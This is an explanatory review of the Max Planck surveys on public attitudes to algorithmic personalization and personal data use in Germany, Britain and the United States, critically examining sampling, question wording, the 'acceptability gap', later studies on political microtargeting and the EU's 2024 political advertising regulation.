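# The Max Planck Surveys of Public Attitudes to Algorithmic Personalization in Germany, Great Britain and the United States

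## Who was surveyed and what they were asked

In autumn 2019, researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin and the University of Bristol surveyed 3,216 people in Germany, Great Britain and the United States about online services that adapt to the individual user. Most respondents accepted personalized recommendations for films and shopping but were much less willing to accept personalized political messages or the collection of the personal data these services depend on. Kozyreva, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2021) call the mismatch between accepting the services and accepting the data collection an "acceptability gap" in *Public attitudes towards algorithmic personalization and use of personal data online*.

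In algorithmic personalization, a computer program uses data about a person to choose what that person sees online. *Artificial Intelligence in Online Environments* (Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), an earlier report on the German results, opens with the question of whether a film provider should suggest a violent film to Ben, a man who dislikes them. A provider that personalizes would keep a record of what Ben watches and what he abandons, compare it with other customers' records, and move horror films down his list. Another subscriber would see different titles on the same site.

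The researchers asked separately about services, data and information. In Ben's case, the service is his list of suggestions, the data is his viewing record, and the information is facts about him, such as his age or temperament, whether he typed them in or the company inferred them.

### The project and its publications

The survey came from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's Center for Adaptive Rationality, whose director is the psychologist Ralph Hertwig. According to the institute's *Research Centers* page, the Center studies how people use simple decision strategies to cope with uncertainty, and uses its findings to make recommendations for citizens and policy makers. Three of Hertwig's co-authors, Anastasia Kozyreva, Stefan Herzog and Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, also worked there. The fourth, Stephan Lewandowsky, was a professor of cognitive science at Bristol.

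The Volkswagen Foundation funded the surveys through its initiative "Artificial Intelligence and the Society of the Future". According to the foundation's *Thematic Focus* page, the initiative was launched in 2017 for social scientists and engineers working together. Hertwig, Lewandowsky, Herzog, Tina Eliassi-Rad and Awais Rashid held a planning grant with "Jekyll and Hyde" in its title and a subtitle about accepting customization while resisting manipulation. So the team already distinguished between welcome and unwelcome personalization when it wrote the questions, which seems relevant because the questionnaire puts film tips and campaign messages in the same list.

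The surveys produced three publications. A report on Germany alone appeared in February 2020. In August 2020 Kozyreva, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues released a preprint on all three countries, with the full questionnaire attached and almost the same title as the later article. The article followed in May 2021 in the journal *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications*. German figures sometimes differ by a point between the report and the article (51% against 52% opposed to personalized newspaper front pages, for example), but these differences don't affect the conclusions. The researchers put the anonymized answers and their analysis code online, so anyone can recompute the numbers.

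### How the samples came about

The survey company Dalia Research conducted the surveys online, questioning 1,065 people in Germany between 13 and 27 September 2019, and 1,092 in Great Britain and 1,059 in the United States that November. All were aged 18 to 65.

Dalia used quota sampling. In this method, the company sets a target number of respondents for each group based on the population's make-up, here by age, gender and education. It then admits willing respondents until every group is full. The sample matches the population on the chosen traits, but within each group it consists of whoever turned up and agreed to take part. Kozyreva and colleagues do not describe how Dalia found its respondents.

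Weighting corrects for imbalances that the quotas leave in the sample. If a group is slightly too small, each of its members counts for slightly more than one person in the percentages. The German sample had 205 people with a university degree or equivalent, but matching the population would have required 226, so each of them counted as about 1.1 people on average. That was one of the larger corrections; in the comparison of weighted and unweighted samples that Kozyreva and colleagues attached to the preprint, most groups change by a few people or not at all.

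The article puts the margin of error at about 3 percentage points for a sample of 1,000. The calculation is short:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.031

The product 0.5 × 0.5 measures how much a yes-or-no answer varies when the population splits evenly, which is the worst case. Dividing it by the sample size and taking the square root gives the typical distance between a sample's result and the true figure, about 1.6 points. About 95% of random samples fall within 1.96 times that distance of the true figure. This margin is about 10 points for a subgroup of 100 people, and about 4 points for a difference between two of the countries, because both countries' figures have sampling error.

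The formula assumes random sampling, but these samples were filled using quotas. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2016) allows pollsters to report a margin of error for such samples but asks them to state their assumption that weighting has removed any difference between sample and population on the opinions in question. The article's methods section gives the margin without stating this assumption. AAPOR also warns that the simple formula usually gives too small a figure. One common reason is uneven weights, but the weights here were so nearly equal that the usual correction leaves the margin at 3 points.

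The European Survey Research Association is stricter about quota samples. In its statement for journalists, *Reporting on Opinion Polls in the Mass Media* (2026), Kohler, Cornesse and Lengfeld class them as non-probability samples. They hold that pollsters cannot calculate a standard margin of error for such samples and can only estimate a margin with a model that imitates random selection. Interviewing more people does not help, they argue, because the larger sample is still made up of unusual people. They are also wary of the word "representative", which Kozyreva and colleagues use for all three samples. Most people whom pollsters contact for random samples now refuse, but Kohler and colleagues maintain that these samples are still less biased. Gnambs, Stein and colleagues showed that random sampling is feasible for a related subject when they questioned a random sample of 1,098 German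 adults about AI in work, healthcare and education for *Attitudes, experiences, and usage intentions of artificial intelligence* (2025).

People who volunteer personal details to an online survey company may be less guarded about their data than average, in which case the surveys would understate the public's objections. This is a guess, and the published results offer no way to check it. Including people over 65 would probably also have made the sample look somewhat less accepting, since acceptance of personalization generally fell with age among the respondents (American men were the exception). It seems reasonable to trust the large majorities in these surveys and to give little weight to differences of a few percentage points.

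### The questionnaire

The median German respondent finished the questionnaire in 5.6 minutes, or about eight seconds for each of its roughly forty questions. The only consistency check that Kozyreva and colleagues describe in the German report is a second question about age, asked at the end.

Respondents first ticked the technical terms they were familiar with, and then the services they had used in the past year, from a list of Facebook, Twitter, Instagram, Google, Amazon and eBay. Only 1% of German respondents had used none of these services.

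The researchers then defined "artificial intelligence," for the rest of the survey, as "self-learning computer programs" that analyze personal data in order to customize what people experience online. This is much narrower than the ordinary sense of the term and reflects the period. The fieldwork took place three years before the release of ChatGPT, when few people had used a chatbot that could hold a conversation. The answers therefore concern recommendation lists, rankings and targeted advertising, not AI in general.

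With the definition in front of them, respondents ticked the situations in which they thought companies commonly use AI. They then read that AI often helps choose the posts they see on social media, and ticked the criteria they thought it used.

The core of the survey was a set of 28 ratings in three blocks. Every question began "How acceptable do you think it is", and the blocks continued differently:

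- For services, the question was about social media and other websites, and whether they may "collect and use data about you and your past online activities" for a given purpose.
- For information, it was about online platforms that use a given fact about the respondent "to create personalized advertising".
- For data, it was about web services and applications, and whether they may "record and use" a given type of information that they collect on their own platform.

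| Block | Items | What respondents rated |
|---|---|---|
| Services | 9 | Commercial advertising; messages from political campaigns; local events; people to follow or befriend; restaurants and shops; films or music; posts in a social media feed; search results; newspaper front pages |
| Information | 11 | Age; gender; ethnicity; marital status; household income; personality; sexual orientation; political views; religious views; personal events such as a wedding; personal tragedies such as a death in the family |
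| Data | 8 | Location history; purchases; browsing and searches; videos watched; likes and shares; typing and scrolling; contacts and how often one is in touch with them; the content of emails and messages |

The wordings of the three questions are less similar than they appear in the table. The services question mentions data collection, the information question concerns only advertising, and the data question names no purpose. These differences complicate any comparison between the blocks.

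Respondents rated each item "very acceptable", "somewhat acceptable", "not very acceptable" or "not acceptable at all", with no middle option or "don't know". People who had never thought about whether a website should record their scrolling still had to choose, and the published percentages include their answers with all the others. Leaving out "don't know" stops hurried respondents from using it to skip a question, but it also makes it impossible to tell firm objections from answers given by people with no real opinion, especially on the more obscure items.

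In the last part, respondents rated how concerned they were about their data privacy, again on a four-point scale, and ticked the privacy settings and tools they had used. The German version used "ein bisschen besorgt" for "somewhat concerned", which is closer to "a little worried" and probably easier to agree to. Finally, respondents placed themselves on a political scale from 1 (left) to 7 (right) and could leave a comment.

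### What respondents knew

The table gives the percentage of respondents who ticked each item.

| | Germany | Great Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Familiar with the term** | | | |
| Artificial intelligence | 86 | 74 | 67 |
| Targeted or personalized advertising | 70 | 58 | 50 |
| Computer algorithms | 58 | 50 | 44 |
| Machine learning | 42 | 31 | 33 |
| Recommender systems | 34 | 12 | 12 |
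| **Think AI is commonly used in** | | | |
| Answers of smart assistants (Siri, Alexa) | 70 | 66 | 63 |
| Ranking of search results | 59 | 52 | 48 |
| Advertising on social media | 57 | 56 | 55 |
| News feeds on social media | 44 | 43 | 44 |
| Partner suggestions on dating sites | 38 | 41 | 40 |

Familiarity here means that people reported knowing "more or less" what a term meant. The survey did not test their knowledge, and they answered before reading its definition of AI. Germans reported the most familiarity with every term, and their lead was most striking for recommender systems, the programs that pick films or products for a user. Part of that lead may come from the wording. The German questionnaire used "Empfehlungsdienste", literally "recommendation services", which a person could work out without having seen it before, while the English term is jargon. (The English questionnaire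 printed with the preprint omits the term from the list, presumably by oversight, since the charts include answers for it.) Few British and American respondents recognized the term, though most of them must have encountered recommender systems when shopping online.

The second half of the table is more informative because it concerns what AI does rather than what people call it. Respondents in all three countries ticked smart assistants most often. These are the only item on the list that talks, so respondents may have relied on the everyday picture of AI rather than the definition they had just read. Fewer than half in any country ticked social media feeds, so Kozyreva and colleagues overstate the result when they write in the article that respondents knew algorithms curate these feeds. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release, *Helpful Customization or Furtive Manipulation?*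 (2020), likewise describes most Germans as well aware that AI is used on the internet, which is fair for assistants and search engines but not for social media feeds.

Two items on the list, Wikipedia articles and a local restaurant's website, were decoys that adapt little to the reader. In each country, at most a quarter of respondents ticked either one. This suggests that people were not ticking at random, but the evidence is weak because anyone who rushed and ticked very few boxes would also have avoided the decoys. Some respondents may likewise have left "news feeds" unticked out of haste rather than ignorance, so the true level of awareness may be higher than 44%.

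Once told in the questionnaire that posts are sorted, respondents had a fair idea of how the sorting works. When asked which criteria decide the posts they see, 55% in Germany, 63% in Great Britain and 66% in the United States chose topics they had shown interest in before. This was the most common answer in each country.

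## Recommendations, news and political advertising

About eight in ten respondents accepted personalized recommendations for films and local events, but fewer than half accepted personalized messages from political campaigns. The table gives the percentage in each country who rated each service "somewhat acceptable" or "very acceptable". The figures for commercial advertising, local events and suggested contacts come from a chart in the preprint by Kozyreva and colleagues.

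| Service | Germany | Great Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local events | 78 | 85 | 88 |
| Films or music | 77 | 84 | 88 |
| Restaurants and shops | 77 | 82 | 89 |
| Search results | 63 | 60 | 71 |
| People to follow or befriend | 57 | 67 | 77 |
| Commercial advertising | 51 | 62 | 67 |
| Newspaper front pages | 48 | 46 | 60 |
| Posts in a social media feed | 43 | 49 | 62 |
| Messages from political campaigns | 39 | 39 | 49 |

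Americans accepted every service more readily than Germans or Britons did. Most Americans accepted personalized news front pages and feeds, while Kozyreva and colleagues conclude that people in Germany and Britain oppose both. The German and British majorities are narrow. With a margin of error of about 3 points, only the 57% of Germans who objected to personalized feeds are clearly more than half. Many respondents had also learned from the questionnaire only a minute or two earlier that AI helps choose the posts in their feeds, so their opinions may have been very new.

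Objections to personalized political messages were more common in Germany and Britain, at 61% in each, than in the United States, at 51%. The American figure is too close to half to support the article's statement that people in all three countries oppose personalized campaigning. The objections were also fairly mild. Nearly two thirds of respondents in each country chose one of the two middle answers, and only 27% of Germans, 28% of Britons and 23% of Americans called such messages "not acceptable at all".

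Americans may object more than these figures suggest. *Are Certain Types of Microtargeting More Acceptable?* (Bon, Dommett and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2020 Pew Research Center survey with a very similar question about social media companies and campaign advertising, in which 77% of Americans found the practice unacceptable. Pew recruits its respondents by random sampling and includes people over 65, whom the Max Planck survey left out. Age alone cannot explain the difference, because people over 65 are about a fifth of American adults, and even if all of them had objected, the Max Planck figure would have risen only from 51% to about 61%. The approaching presidential election or the difference in how respondents were recruited probably accounts for much of the rest.

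### From film tips to campaign messages

Comparing films with campaign messages exaggerates the dislike of political personalization, because campaign messages are also advertising and many people dislike any advertising. The table therefore splits the fall in acceptance, in percentage points, into two steps, from films to commercial advertising and from commercial advertising to campaign messages.

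| | Germany | Great Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| From films or music to commercial advertising | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| From commercial advertising to political messages | 12 | 23 | 18 |
| Total | 38 | 45 | 39 |

In Germany, about two thirds of the fall in acceptance came before the step from commercial to political advertising. That step was almost twice as large in Britain, where more people accepted commercial advertising but the same share, 39%, accepted political advertising. One possible reason is that British respondents answered during a general election campaign, when they had recent experience of party advertising.

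The split is only a rough guide because film recommendations and advertisements differ in several ways. For instance, people browsing a film site usually want suggestions, while hardly anyone goes online to look for advertisements. Still, the German respondents seem to object mostly to personalized advertising in general.

### Two opposite answers about political views

In the Max Planck survey, 71% of Germans rejected the use of their political views to personalize advertising, but two years later Bon and colleagues found that 71% of Germans considered it fairly or very acceptable for campaigners to use political views. Among Americans, acceptance was 51% in the Max Planck survey and 77.5% in the later one.

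Bon and colleagues used surveys taken around elections. The polling company YouGov questioned 4,920 Germans in the weeks before the federal election of 2021 and 3,956 Americans before the presidential election of 2020. A Dutch company, I&O, surveyed 1,264 people in the Netherlands in early 2021. Among those who rated campaigns' use of data on political views, 67% accepted it. The Dutch figure is harder to interpret because respondents rated only the kinds of data that they had already said campaigns use.

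The questions differed in who was using the information and why. The Max Planck question did not mention campaigners, so most respondents probably pictured advertising for products. Bon and colleagues told respondents that campaigners sometimes target messages at "different groups of voters", then asked whether they may use each kind of information for this. Parties have always tried to work out who their supporters are, but a shoe company has no obvious reason to know how its customers vote. For this reason, Bon and colleagues had predicted that political views would be an exception among private facts.

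YouGov also offered a "don't know" answer, which Bon and colleagues removed before calculating percentages, whereas the Max Planck respondents had to either accept or object. This difference can explain only a small part of the reversal. The statistical analysis of the item on political views includes 3,984 of the 4,920 Germans, so at least that many gave a rating. Even if all the others had objected, acceptance would have fallen only to about 58%, still twice the 29% in the Max Planck survey.

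Ratings of other personal information also suggest that the purpose of the advertising explains most of the reversal. Between the Max Planck survey and the later one, German acceptance of the use of sexual orientation went from 29% to 27%, and of religious views from 28% to 32%. If the later sample had simply been more relaxed about personal data, these figures would have risen more. Gender was an exception, with acceptance falling from 64% to 44%, perhaps because people see why a clothing shop would want to know it but not why a political party would.

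In the Max Planck survey, 61% of Germans rejected personalized campaign messages, but the question mentioned collecting data on people's past online activities. People can object to that data collection and still accept that a party sends one leaflet to its supporters and another to undecided voters. The 61% is therefore good evidence of unease about online tracking for political ends, but weaker evidence of opposition to political targeting in general.

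### Messages from a party people like

None of these questions named a party, so respondents had to imagine the sender. Vliegenthart, Vrielink and colleagues (2024), in *Citizens' Acceptance of Data-Driven Political Campaigning*, tested how much the sender matters with an experiment in 25 countries. In February 2023 the survey company Kantar showed 14,390 people three short descriptions each of a targeted political advertisement. The researchers varied four features at random:

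- The sender was either a party the respondent liked and had voted for, or one the respondent disliked and would never consider.
- The party had used either the respondent's past activity on social media, or a combination of social media use, emailing behaviour, location and employment history.
- The subject was either climate change or immigration, and respondents separately rated how important each issue was to them.
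- The advertisement ended with a call either to vote in general or to vote only for the sender.

After each description, respondents rated seven statements, such as whether the tactics were fair, from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). Vliegenthart and colleagues averaged the seven answers into one acceptability score. They discarded the fastest tenth of responses in each country, which left 38,436 scores.

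The average score was 3.24, below the scale's midpoint of 4. Advertisements from a liked party scored 3.34 and those from a disliked party 3.14. The more detailed use of data lowered the score by 0.07 points after controlling for the other features, and the call to vote for the sender lowered it by 0.08. Advertisements about an issue the respondent considered highly important scored 0.24 points higher than those about an issue the respondent considered unimportant. Together, the four features account for a difference of about 0.6 points between the most and least acceptable advertisements, on a scale that spans 6 points.

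These effects are small. Respondents also rated the third description 0.12 points lower than the first regardless of its content, so fatigue or irritation affected ratings more than the kind of data the party had used. That comparison is limited, however, because both versions involved monitoring the respondent's social media activity. An advertisement that used no personal data might have scored much better. Respondents were also judging descriptions, and a real advertisement from a favourite party might win them over more easily or might unsettle them.

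Vliegenthart and colleagues found in their experiment that people were lukewarm even about their own party's targeted advertising. Some Max Planck respondents in 2019 probably rejected political messages because they pictured the other side sending them, but the experiment suggests that this does not fully explain the Max Planck findings.

### Political leaning, age and gender

Kozyreva and colleagues report "no political polarization" in any of the three countries. They averaged each person's ratings of the nine services and rescaled the result to run from 0 (everything "not acceptable at all") to 1 (everything "very acceptable"). They did the same for information and data. Acceptance levels were similar across the seven positions on the left–right scale. From this they argue that voters of all leanings would support rules on personalized political advertising.

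An average of nine services is too coarse to support that argument well, because it can hide a difference on a single service. If people on the right rated political messages one full step higher than people on the left, "somewhat acceptable" instead of "not very acceptable", and rated everything else the same, the averages would differ by only 0.04. This is because one step is a third of the scale and political messages are one item in nine. The difference would be too small to notice in a chart of the averages. Kozyreva and colleagues do not report ratings of political messages alone by political leaning, although their public data would allow it.

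Some of the groups are also very small. Only 27 Germans placed themselves on the far right and 29 on the right, and the margin of error on a percentage for 27 people is about 19 points. About half the respondents in each country chose the exact centre, and they may include many people with little interest in politics. Respondents were asked about left and right rather than parties, so their answers cannot show whether Republicans and Democrats disagree.

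Both later studies found that people on the right were somewhat more accepting. Bon and colleagues found that right-leaning Germans were more accepting of the use of five of the nine personal facts, and right-leaning Americans of four. Religious views and major life events were among these in both countries. The differences were modest. The largest German difference was on religious views, where each step to the right raised the odds of a more accepting answer by about 9%. Political leaning made no clear difference to how Germans or Americans rated the use of political views.

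Vliegenthart and colleagues found that each step to the right on an 11-point left-right scale added 0.07 points to the acceptability score. The difference between the two ends of the scale is therefore 0.7 points, slightly more than the combined effect of all four features of the advertisement. Left and right mean different things across the 25 countries, so the figure is a poor guide to any one of them. Overall, the evidence suggests that people on the left and right do not hold opposing views on political targeting, but "no polarization" is too strong if it means that political leaning makes no difference.

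Age mattered more consistently. In the Max Planck survey, acceptance fell with age for services, information and data, and even American men became less accepting after about 40. Bon and colleagues, whose surveys had no upper age limit, found that older Germans and Americans were less accepting of the use of every personal fact on the list. The German estimates imply that the odds of giving a more accepting answer were roughly half as high for a 70-year-old as for a 30-year-old.

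The Max Planck survey left out people over 65, who are about a quarter of German adults, but this probably inflated acceptance only slightly. If their acceptance of political messages were 10 percentage points lower than younger people's, including them would lower the German figure from 39% to between 36% and 37%, and the order of the services would hardly change.

Kozyreva and colleagues found no noteworthy difference between men and women in Germany and Britain, but American men were slightly more accepting than American women. Bon and colleagues found that men were more accepting of the use of several kinds of data in Germany too. Their German sample was more than four times as large, so they could detect differences that the earlier survey would have missed.

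### The case for a ban and the case against

Kozyreva and colleagues recommend personalization that "does not extend to political advertising", partly to protect democracy. They argue that when each voter sees different messages, the public loses open debate and a shared picture of reality. They cite the accusation that Donald Trump's 2016 campaign targeted 3.5 million Black Americans with negative advertisements about Hillary Clinton to deter them from voting, and the Russian Internet Research Agency's use of ethnicity to target divisive advertisements before the same election. They also cite research on Facebook's advertisement pricing, which favours messages that match a user's existing interests. This gives campaigns a reason to address people who already agree with them, and could deepen political divisions.

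The rest of their case is that the public objects. The surveys support this for Germany and Britain, though much of the German objection applies to advertising in general. The democratic argument does not depend on the surveys, because if targeting keeps people from voting, it does harm whether or not they mind it. The examples of Trump and the Russian agency show what campaigns have allegedly attempted, but not how many votes they changed.

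Bon and colleagues reply that a blanket ban is too crude because people distinguish between kinds of data. Majorities in all three countries they studied accepted the use of age and political views, and majorities rejected the use of sexual orientation. Minority voters were often more accepting than others. The odds of a more accepting answer about the use of ethnicity were about twice as high among Black Americans as among white Americans, and Germans with a migration background were more accepting of most kinds of data. Broadcasting may not reach small communities well, so a ban could leave campaigns with fewer ways to get these voters to vote.

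Bon and colleagues acknowledge that they did not find strong public support for personalized political advertising. Respondents judged each personal fact separately, while campaigns can combine many such facts into a profile, which people may find much more objectionable. The suggestion that minority voters had good experiences of targeting is also a guess, because the researchers did not ask them about it. The evidence supports rules that distinguish between kinds of data rather than a complete ban, but it doesn't show that voters would miss targeted advertising.

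### European law and the platforms' withdrawal

The European Union has since chosen strict conditions instead of a ban. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024) has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission. An advertiser or platform may use personal data to target online political advertising only if it meets three conditions:

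- It collected the data from the person concerned, which rules out buying the data from a broker.
- The person has explicitly consented to the use of the data for political advertising, separately from any other consent.
- The targeting involves no profiling with specially protected data, a category that includes political opinions, ethnic origin, religious beliefs and sexual orientation.

The regulation also forbids targeting anyone known with reasonable certainty to be at least a year below voting age. People who refuse consent must still be able to use the service, without political advertising. Those who see a targeted advertisement must be able to find out which groups it was aimed at, what kinds of data the advertiser used and whether AI helped to select them. Parties may still write to their own members and subscribers, as long as they do not use personal data to select among them.

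The law prohibits profiling based on political opinions even when the person consents. This prohibition is consistent with the answers Germans gave about personalized advertising in 2019, but it conflicts with the answers most of them gave about campaigners in 2021.

The largest platforms decided not to operate under these rules. Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political advertising in the EU. In *An update on political advertising in the European Union*, Kroeber-Riel (2024) wrote for the company that the law defines political advertising too broadly to identify it reliably, and that there is no reliable data on local elections in 27 countries. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, followed on 6 October 2025. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), Meta objects in particular to the limits on targeting, which it argues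 would make advertisements less relevant. Both withdrawals go further than the law, which permits untargeted political advertising and, with consent, some targeting. Neither withdrawal extends to Britain or the United States.

Enforcement has been patchy. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) describes systemic failures by social media platforms to enforce their rules on political advertising during Hungary's April 2026 election. In September, The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) reported that Irish politicians' advertisements were still appearing, and that Meta rejected them when alerted to them.

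Critics also dispute who benefits from the restrictions. In Liberties' *Google's Political Advertising Ban in Europe Will Restrict Political Discourse Online*, civil society groups say they fear that voters will encounter a narrower range of political views. Who Targets Me, a group that tracks online political advertising, calculates in *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026) that Germany's far-right AfD accounted for only 2.75% of spending on political advertising on the major platforms before the 2025 federal election. The Greens spent about ten times as much, and the centre-right CDU and centre-left SPD each spent about five times as much. These figures show which parties had relied on the advertising they lost, but not how many votes it had brought them.

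Politicians can still post on Meta's platforms without paying, and the company's algorithms determine which users see those posts. In 2019, 57% of Germans objected to personalized feeds, nearly as many as the 61% who objected to personalized campaign messages.

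## The gap between accepting services and accepting data collection

Respondents in all three countries accepted personalized services more readily than they accepted companies using their information and data. The table gives the percentage who rated each item "somewhat acceptable" or "very acceptable". Several of the figures come from a chart in the preprint by Kozyreva and colleagues.

| | Germany | Great Britain | United States |
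|---|---|---|---|
| **Information used for advertising** | | | |
| Gender | 64 | 63 | 74 |
| Age | 59 | 63 | 70 |
| Marital status | 39 | 52 | 62 |
| Ethnicity | 39 | 46 | 57 |
| Personality | 38 | 54 | 68 |
| Personal events | 32 | 42 | 55 |
| Political views | 29 | 41 | 51 |
| Sexual orientation | 29 | 38 | 49 |
| Religious views | 28 | 40 | 47 |
| Household income | 23 | 34 | 40 |
| Personal tragedies | 17 | 22 | 34 |
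| **Data recorded by websites** | | | |
| Videos watched | 44 | 52 | 62 |
| Purchases | 44 | 47 | 51 |
| Likes and shares | 43 | 54 | 65 |
| Typing and scrolling | 38 | 41 | 49 |
| Browsing and searches | 37 | 42 | 47 |
| Location history | 31 | 43 | 45 |
| Contacts | 23 | 34 | 40 |
| Content of emails and messages | 16 | 19 | 28 |

Gender and age were the only items that a majority accepted in all three countries. More people objected to household income than to political or religious views, with 77% objecting in Germany, 66% in Britain and 60% in the United States. The same percentages objected to websites recording whom people communicate with and how often. For location history, the figures were 69%, 57% and 55%, and for browsing and searches they were 63%, 58% and 53%. Opposition was firmest for the content of emails and messages, which 69% of Germans, 61% of Britons and 52% of Americans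 called "not acceptable at all".

Kozyreva and colleagues conclude that people "generally oppose" the collection and use of personal information. That is a fair description of Germany, where a majority accepted only 2 of the 19 items, but it fits Americans poorly. A majority of Americans accepted 10, although two of those majorities (for political views and purchases) are too narrow to be certain.

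### Calculating the gap

Kozyreva and colleagues compared the blocks using the acceptance levels described earlier, in which the four possible answers count as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A respondent's acceptability gap is their acceptance level for services minus their level for information or for data.

Take an invented respondent, Anna, who rates all nine services "somewhat acceptable". Her acceptance level for services is 0.67. Of the eight kinds of data, she rates two "somewhat acceptable", four "not very acceptable" and two "not acceptable at all":

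(2 × 2/3 + 4 × 1/3 + 2 × 0) / 8 ≈ 0.33

Anna's gap is therefore 0.33. Suppose the researchers had not asked about the two items she rejected outright, perhaps her emails and contacts. Dividing the same sum by six gives 0.44, which reduces her gap by a third, to 0.22, even though her views have not changed.

The size of the gap also depends heavily on which services and kinds of data the researchers asked about. On average, 59% of Germans accepted a given service and 35% accepted a given kind of data, a difference of about 25 points before rounding. Without the three most popular services (local events, films or music, and restaurants and shops), the difference would be 16 points. It would fall from 22 to 12 points in Britain and from 24 to 16 in the United States. These are differences in percentages, not in acceptance levels, but differences in acceptance levels would also shrink. Leaving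 out campaign messages would widen the gap. A gap remains after each of these changes, so it isn't just a product of the list.

### How large and how common it was

Kozyreva and colleagues measured the gap by comparing median acceptance levels. In Germany, the median for services was higher than the medians for information and data by about a quarter of the scale. The difference was about a fifth of the scale in Britain. In the United States, it was a sixth for information and a fifth for data.

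They describe this gap as "as much as one step" on the rating scale, which overstates it. One step is a third of the scale, so even the German gap is only about three quarters of a step. A gap of roughly that size would result if three in four people changed their rating from "somewhat acceptable" to "not very acceptable" and everyone else kept the same rating.

Depending on the country, 64% to 75% of respondents rated services as more acceptable than both information and data, and 84% to 89% rated services as more acceptable than at least one of the two. Acceptance was lower for information and data than for services among both men and women and at all ages.

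Any positive difference counted as a gap, however small. If Anna had rated every service and every kind of data "somewhat acceptable" except for a single "not very acceptable" for her emails, her gap for data would have been 0.04, and she would have counted the same as someone who welcomed every service and rejected all data collection. Chance alone would also produce many gaps. If each respondent's three acceptance levels were equally likely to fall in any order, services would rank highest for a third of respondents and above at least one of the other two for two thirds. Services actually ranked highest for 64% to 75% of respondents, about twice what chance would give, which is strong evidence of a real pattern. They ranked above at least one of the others for 84% to 89%, but this is less informative because chance would give 67%.

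A gap also need not involve a contradiction. A person who finds services "very acceptable" and data collection "somewhat acceptable" accepts both but has a gap of 0.33. People can also accept a service while objecting to the collection of some kinds of data, because no service on the list requires all eight kinds. A film site, for example, can make suggestions without reading anyone's email. Because the measure averages across all eight, objecting to the most intrusive kinds widens a person's gap even if the services they approve of could do without that data.

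### Conflicting values or lack of awareness

Kozyreva and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gap but don't decide between them. One is that people want both privacy and personalized services, and these values conflict. In daily life they have to act as though they had settled on a compromise, but in a survey they can express both wishes fully. The other is that users may not realize that companies like Facebook or Google Maps need data on their behaviour to customize a feed or suggest a place. In support of this second explanation, Kozyreva and colleagues cite a 2019 Pew Research Center report in which 74% of Americans did not know that Facebook kept a list of their interests and traits.

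The wording of the survey counts against the awareness explanation. The services question mentioned collecting data, so anyone who accepted film recommendations had just read that they involve data collection. Respondents may still have had little idea which data a given service uses, and the Pew finding makes that plausible. But people can be unaware of Facebook's list and still know that personalization requires data.

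A later experiment tested what happens when people learn that a service needs their data. Aguirre, Roseth and Santamaria (2024), in *Does Reluctance to Share Personal Data Reduce Citizen Demand for Personalized Services?*, emailed 54,500 subscribers to mailing lists run by the Inter-American Development Bank, which lends to governments in Latin America and the Caribbean. The 2,813 people who completed the survey read about two hypothetical public services, a scholarship and a health checkup. The researchers assigned them at random to one of three versions:

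- a detailed description of the benefits;
- the same description, plus a notice that the government would need personal data;
- the notice alone, without the detailed benefits.

Adding the notice to the description reduced interest in either service by about 3 percentage points. Adding the description to the notice raised interest by about 5 points for the scholarship and 6 for the checkup. Interest was between roughly 85% and 95% in every group.

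Telling people about the data barely made the services less attractive, which suggests that the acceptability gap does not come mainly from ignorance. The respondents were unusual, though, since many had enrolled in online courses on digital government and only about 5% of those contacted completed the survey. A scholarship is also worth more to most people than a better-targeted advertisement. Aguirre and colleagues cite research by Prince and Wallsten (2022) in which Germans wanted payment for receiving personalized advertisements on their phones, while Latin Americans were willing to pay for them, so telling people about the data might well have a larger effect in Germany.

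Some evidence supports the idea of conflicting values. *Data Privacy and Digital Demand* (2022), a working paper that combines survey answers with behavioural data, reports that people with stronger privacy concerns authorized more data sharing because they also wanted digital services more. Such people would probably show a large gap in a survey like the Max Planck one. This makes the explanation credible, but it doesn't show that conflicting values produced the gap in 2019, since the Max Planck team did not ask respondents how they weighed privacy against services.

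### The part played by the questions

Much of the gap may simply come from differences in wording between the blocks of questions. The services question specified what respondents would get but was vague about the data, while the data question specified the data but mentioned no benefit. Someone could consistently accept a film site using viewing records to suggest films and object to websites recording viewing for no stated reason, and their answers would still show a gap.

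The ratings allow a partial test. The next table pairs each of five services with a kind of data it would obviously use, and shows how much higher acceptance was for the service than for collecting the data, in percentage points.

| Service and data | Germany | Great Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants and shops; location history | 46 | 39 | 44 |
| People to follow or befriend; contacts | 34 | 33 | 37 |
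| Films or music; videos watched | 33 | 32 | 26 |
| Search results; browsing and searches | 26 | 18 | 24 |
| Posts in a social media feed; likes and shares | 0 | −5 | −3 |

For social media feeds, there is no gap. In Britain and the United States, slightly more people accepted the recording of likes and shares than accepted a feed that uses them. Respondents found the recording of likes about as acceptable as the recording of videos watched, so it is hard to attribute this to likes being less private than other data. The film and feed pairs differ almost entirely in how many people accepted the service. In Germany, 77% accepted film recommendations and only 43% accepted personalized feeds.

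The gap seems to depend on whether people want the service. People who want a service accept data collection for it but remain wary of the same collection described on its own. For services they don't want, such as feeds, there is little or no gap. Conflicting values would explain this pattern reasonably well, but so would lower ratings for data collection because the question mentioned no benefit. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, but an experiment could, by asking some respondents whether a site may record the videos they watch and others whether it may do so to recommend films.

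The information block concerned only advertising, so it is better compared with personalized commercial advertising than with all nine services, which would mix a dislike of advertising with a dislike of sharing personal facts. In Germany, average acceptance was 23 points lower for the eleven facts than for the nine services, but only 15 points lower than for personalized commercial advertising. The corresponding figures are 19 and 17 points in Britain, and 17 and 12 in the United States. Some gap remains in each country, as one would expect, because the list includes facts such as deaths in the family, which people may not want used even if they accept advertisements chosen by age.

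### The same data for a service or an advertisement

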